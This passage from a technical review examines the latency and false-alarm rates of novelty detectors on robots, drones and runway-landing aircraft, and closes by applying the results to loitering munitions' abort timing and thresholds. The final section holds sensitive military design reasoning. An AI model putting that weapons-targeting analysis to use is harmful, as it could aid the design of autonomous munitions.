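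The threshold was low, at the 80th percentile of familiar scores, so one familiar image in five would raise a flag. With a score every 0.54 seconds, a robot on a clear lane would make a false stop every 2.7 seconds on average. A threshold at the 95th percentile would increase that interval to 11 seconds, but the robot would also brake later. Yuhas and colleagues recalculated the stopping distances for other thresholds and found that the robot would stop closer to the obstacle at higher thresholds, while at lower ones it would stop when the obstacle was still too far away to matter. Every run had an obstacle, so the trial did not measure how often the robot would stop on a clear lane.

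*RAPT* (2026) tested a detector on a humanoid robot in both normal and abnormal runs. The detector identifies abnormal readings across the robot's many control channels, and a simpler check flags readings outside their usual range. Together they flagged 56 of 63 abnormal runs and one of 15 normal ones. Because the samples are small, one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 30 percent, and five collisions in 40 with a rate from 4 to 27 percent.

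### Sharing a small computer with an object detector

Unlike the 2021 robot, the newer Duckiebot in *Demo Abstract* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) also had to run an object detector. Its 2-gigabyte Jetson Nano ran this alongside the lane-following program and a version of the motion detector by Feng and colleagues. When the researchers dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, the novelty detector stopped the robot. On a clear track, the robot could reach the end without a false alarm.

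Running alone, the novelty detector took an average of 53 milliseconds. With all three programs running, its response time stayed below 800 milliseconds. The lane-following program still met its deadlines, but the object detector took far longer than the 163 milliseconds it needed alone. Yuhas and Easwaran think it slowed down because the processor was fully occupied and the memory was full, which forced the computer to keep moving data to slower storage. A novelty detector can therefore delay the network it is supposed to check. The paper does not give the number of runs, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how often it fails.

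In later work, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, chose the settings of both networks together. Their simulated car brakes if the object detector finds an obstacle or the novelty detector flags the image. Both networks ran in turn on a real Jetson Nano and had 250 milliseconds per image. If a network missed the deadline, the software discarded its work and took no action. The researchers looked for the settings with the lowest risk:

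risk = 3 × P(no braking for a hazard) + 1 × P(braking without a hazard)

The weights reflect that a head-on crash is more severe than a collision from behind. The best object detector on its own had a risk of 0.63. The best combination used the same share of the GPU's time, about 92 percent, and reduced the risk by two-thirds, to 0.21. The paper's figure of 42.3 percent is the difference between the two risks in percentage points.

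To make room for the novelty detector, the object detector had to use images of 160 by 160 pixels instead of 192 by 192, which is 31 percent fewer pixels. A drone looking for vehicles less than 20 pixels wide might lose more from the lower resolution than it gained from novelty detection. An autoencoder that also had to run its decoder missed so many deadlines that it did worse in every experiment. No combination was feasible at 200 milliseconds per image. The risk was 0.27 at 333 milliseconds, so extra time did not help once accuracy had become the limit.

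The test counted heavy rain as novel, and eight of the ten rain levels in the simulated images fell in that category. A novelty detector looks more valuable in such a test than it would on roads where most weather is familiar. The calculation also treats each image as independent, although rain persists from one frame to the next and braking changes what the camera sees.

### Monitors for landing and forest flight

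If a drone fails over a city, it needs a landing place away from roads and buildings. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) used a network that labels every pixel of a camera image to propose landing zones, then tested several ways of checking them (*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*). The simplest check runs the network again on a full-resolution patch around each zone. Another, which needs more computation, adds ten passes with Monte Carlo dropout.

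The researchers measured the benefit with a hazard score from 0 to 1, which is 1 if a zone contains any road, building or car. On unaltered photographs, the full-resolution check lowered the average hazard by 0.144 and took 2.1 seconds per image. Adding dropout increased the reduction to 0.148 and the time to 34.5 seconds. The researchers also altered the images to imitate fog, motion blur, changed brightness and two camera faults. Adding dropout made no difference in four of these tests and gave a slightly worse result in the fifth. They suggest that dropout did little because the network had only two dropout layers.

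Across all the tests, the checks took 0.5 to 3.3 seconds per image without dropout and 24 to 47 seconds with it. The photographs show cities from a height of about 50 metres, and a drone descending from there at 5 metres per second would reach the ground in 10 seconds, before any of the dropout checks had finished. The tests used 70 stored photographs, so no drone had to act on the results. The group's earlier paper, *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), found that a monitor could discard large areas of road that the network had missed but still overlooked many regions containing roads. It suggested trying lighter networks that could run on a drone's own GPU.

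In April 2026 a group that included researchers from the defence company Thales published a study of aircraft that find the runway by camera. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three inexpensive checks on a small YOLO detector:

- whether the aircraft's position and attitude are normal for a landing
- whether the image's brightness, saturation, edges and overall variety are within the range of the training images
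- whether the logits behind each box are similar to those of correct detections.

The detector made errors on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic images. Together, the three checks caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct results on another 31 percent of the images. In total they discarded 41 percent of the images, and the error rate among the rest was still 17.7 percent. The logit check alone discarded 11 percent and left an error rate of 18.1 percent, so adding the other two checks discarded many more images but lowered the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

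The ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With the heaviest random noise, the detector failed on 82 percent of images, and the logit check caught only about one in 17 of these failures. The check on brightness and other image properties caught them all because it rejected every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many usable images for safety-critical use. They tested single images, with no flight and no deadline. An aircraft that can wait for the next image may tolerate more rejections than one that needs an answer immediately.

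An uncertainty check built into a drone's network may also do too little to prevent crashes. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, simulated drone flights through forests using a network with an ensemble of five small output heads. Strong disagreement between the heads was meant to slow the drone to a hover, but with one trained version of the network, the drone crashed on 72 percent of 180 missions.

The drone often moved towards places its camera could not see. The five heads shared one camera view, so an obstacle outside it could not make their outputs differ. Adding a separate safety program that kept obstacles in memory for 15 seconds cut the crash rate to 22 percent, but the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 3 to 23 percent. Lee measured timing on a data-centre GPU, so the study gives little evidence of speed on a drone's own computer.

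### How much speed a delay costs

Solving the stopping formula of Krishnan and colleagues for v gives the highest safe speed for a delay T, a sensing range d and a deceleration a:

v = a(√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

The table uses a sensing range of 10 metres. The shortest delay is the Swedish pursuit drone's latency target, and 0.15 seconds is five times that. The Duckiebot's median was 0.54 seconds, and 3 seconds is close to the slowest landing check without dropout. The last column shows how far a vehicle flies during each delay without braking.

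| Delay | Safe speed, braking at 5 m/s² | Safe speed, braking at 50 m/s² | Distance flown at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 s | 9.9 m/s | 30.2 m/s | 0.6 m |
| 0.15 s | 9.3 m/s | 25.0 m/s | 3 m |
| 0.54 s | 7.7 m/s | 14.6 m/s | 10.8 m |
| 3 s | 3.0 m/s | 3.3 m/s | 60 m |

Increasing the delay from 0.03 to 0.15 seconds lowers the drone's safe speed by only 6 percent with gentle braking, but by 17 percent with hard braking. The difference comes from the time the drone would need to brake from its top safe speed if there were no delay. This time is √(2d/a), where d is the distance available for stopping and a is the deceleration. It is 2 seconds with gentle braking and 0.63 seconds with hard braking. A delay matters once it becomes a noticeable fraction of this time, so a slow detector reduces an agile drone's safe speed by a larger percentage than a sluggish drone's.

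Krishnan and colleagues call their model a roofline because a graph of safe speed against decisions per second rises and then levels off. A faster computer allows faster flight only up to the bend in the graph, which they call the knee point. Beyond it, flying faster requires stronger motors, a lighter drone or a sensor with a longer range. In one of their examples, going from one decision a second to 100 raised the safe speed from 10 to 30 metres per second, but another hundredfold increase made almost no difference.

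To check the model, Krishnan and colleagues built four drones with the same frame but different computers and weights. Each drone flew towards an obstacle 3 metres away and tried to stop in time, with five attempts at each speed. For the lightest drone, the model predicted a safe speed of 2.13 metres per second, but the drone overshot twice at 2.0 and always stopped in time only at 1.9. The model's predictions were too high, partly because it leaves out air resistance, so a designer should leave a margin below the predicted speed.

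These flights tested the effect of braking much more than the effect of delay. All the drones made ten decisions a second, and none had to run a neural network to recognise the obstacle. The predicted speed of the lightest drone implies braking at only about 0.8 metres per second squared. At that rate, eliminating the delay would have raised its safe speed by less than 0.1 metres per second.

A computer's weight lowers a in the formula. On one research drone, the model predicts that adding a second Jetson TX2 and its heat sink would cut the safe speed by 33 percent. A single TX2 already ran that drone's small navigation network 178 times a second, well above the knee point of about 43 times a second. Running five passes of the network in a row for each decision would still allow 36 decisions a second. An ensemble on the existing computer would therefore reduce the safe speed very little,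 far less than adding a second computer to run it. A larger object detector would leave less spare capacity.

### Ways to gain time

A drone may be able to keep flying safely while a slow check runs. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, using quadrotors in simulation and in real flights resembling a delivery service. A small language model turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the software compares that list with stored lists from normal flights. This comparison runs 20 times a second on a Jetson AGX Orin, 357 times as fast as a query to GPT-4 over the internet, which implies that the query takes about 18 seconds.

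When the fast check flags an anomaly, a larger language model classifies it as dangerous, like a burning landing pad, or harmless, like many unusual sights. While the drone waits for the answer, its flight software allows only movements that keep both the original route and the alternatives, such as landing in a field, within reach. Engineers must set a maximum waiting time in advance, and the method protects the drone only if the answer arrives within that time. Sinha and colleagues suggest a field test to find the usual upper limit on network delay, but under jamming there might be no such limit.

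A robot that can stand still has even more time. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), a walking robot used models running on another computer to read gauges in an office. One classification took about three minutes, mostly because of the network. If a distant gauge was too blurry, the robot zoomed in and tried again, which is a more useful response to a novelty flag than stopping.

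Detecting aircraft from farther away also leaves more time for a novelty check. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. It can reliably detect one kind of drone at 287 metres and a larger one at 525 metres, which leaves 13 to 14 seconds in a head-on encounter. A half-second check would use about 4 percent of that time.

The margin is much smaller when an object approaches at close range. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, threw balls at a drone that used radar and a Raspberry Pi 4B to dodge them. They calculate the distance by which the drone has to react as

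critical distance = R + c·(t + √(2y/a))

Here R is the combined size of the drone and the ball, including uncertainty about their positions, c is the speed at which they approach each other, and t is the delay before the drone reacts. The square root is the time the drone needs to move y metres sideways. The 2021 analysis in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* adds the time a quadrotor needs to rotate before it can dodge.

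The radar drone avoided the ball in all 20 tethered flights and all 39 free-flight manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 metres per second. Processing a radar frame took 14 milliseconds, and tracking the ball and deciding to dodge typically took another 61 milliseconds. The movement took 0.33 seconds. The system had no novelty detector, but adding one that averages its score over several frames would cause the same kind of decision delay. At the highest closing speed, a delay of 0.54 seconds, like the Duckiebot's, would add almost 8 metres to the critical distance.

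### Munitions cannot stop

The braking formula does not apply to a munition, which can only change course or abort. The munition travels the full distances in the last column of the table, and at 200 metres per second those distances would be ten times as long.

The time available for a novelty check is the time to impact minus the time needed to turn away. Suppose a munition flying at 20 metres per second has to move 20 metres sideways to miss its target, and can accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared. Turning away takes 2 seconds. If the target comes into view at 100 metres, impact is 5 seconds away, which leaves 3 seconds for the check. At 50 metres, only half a second is left. A five-network ensemble that needs 0.15 seconds would still finish in time, but a detector as slow as the Duckiebot's would not.

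The robot trials are useful evidence about such deadlines, because competing programs and full memory can delay a detector on any small computer. The delays would probably be shorter on a Jetson Orin, which is much faster than a Raspberry Pi 3B+. But a weapon's designers would still need to know its slowest response, and neither Duckiebot trial was long enough to establish that for rare events.

The trials are much weaker evidence of whether a munition would recognise that a target is unfamiliar. Their novel inputs were confetti, rain and obstacles in an empty lane, which are easier to distinguish from normal images than one military vehicle is from another. The trials also included no attempts to deceive the robots.

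The consequences of a false alarm also differ between platforms. A Duckiebot that stops unnecessarily loses a few seconds, so its designers could accept a threshold that flags one familiar image in five. A munition that aborted that often would seldom complete its mission, so its designers would probably choose a threshold that raises fewer false alarms but misses more novel objects. Aircraft approaching a runway fall between the two, because a pilot can usually break off the landing and try again. They also have a known destination, so a system can check their position against a normal approach. A munition searching for moving vehicles has no such reference, and jamming may leave it unable to fix its own position accurately.
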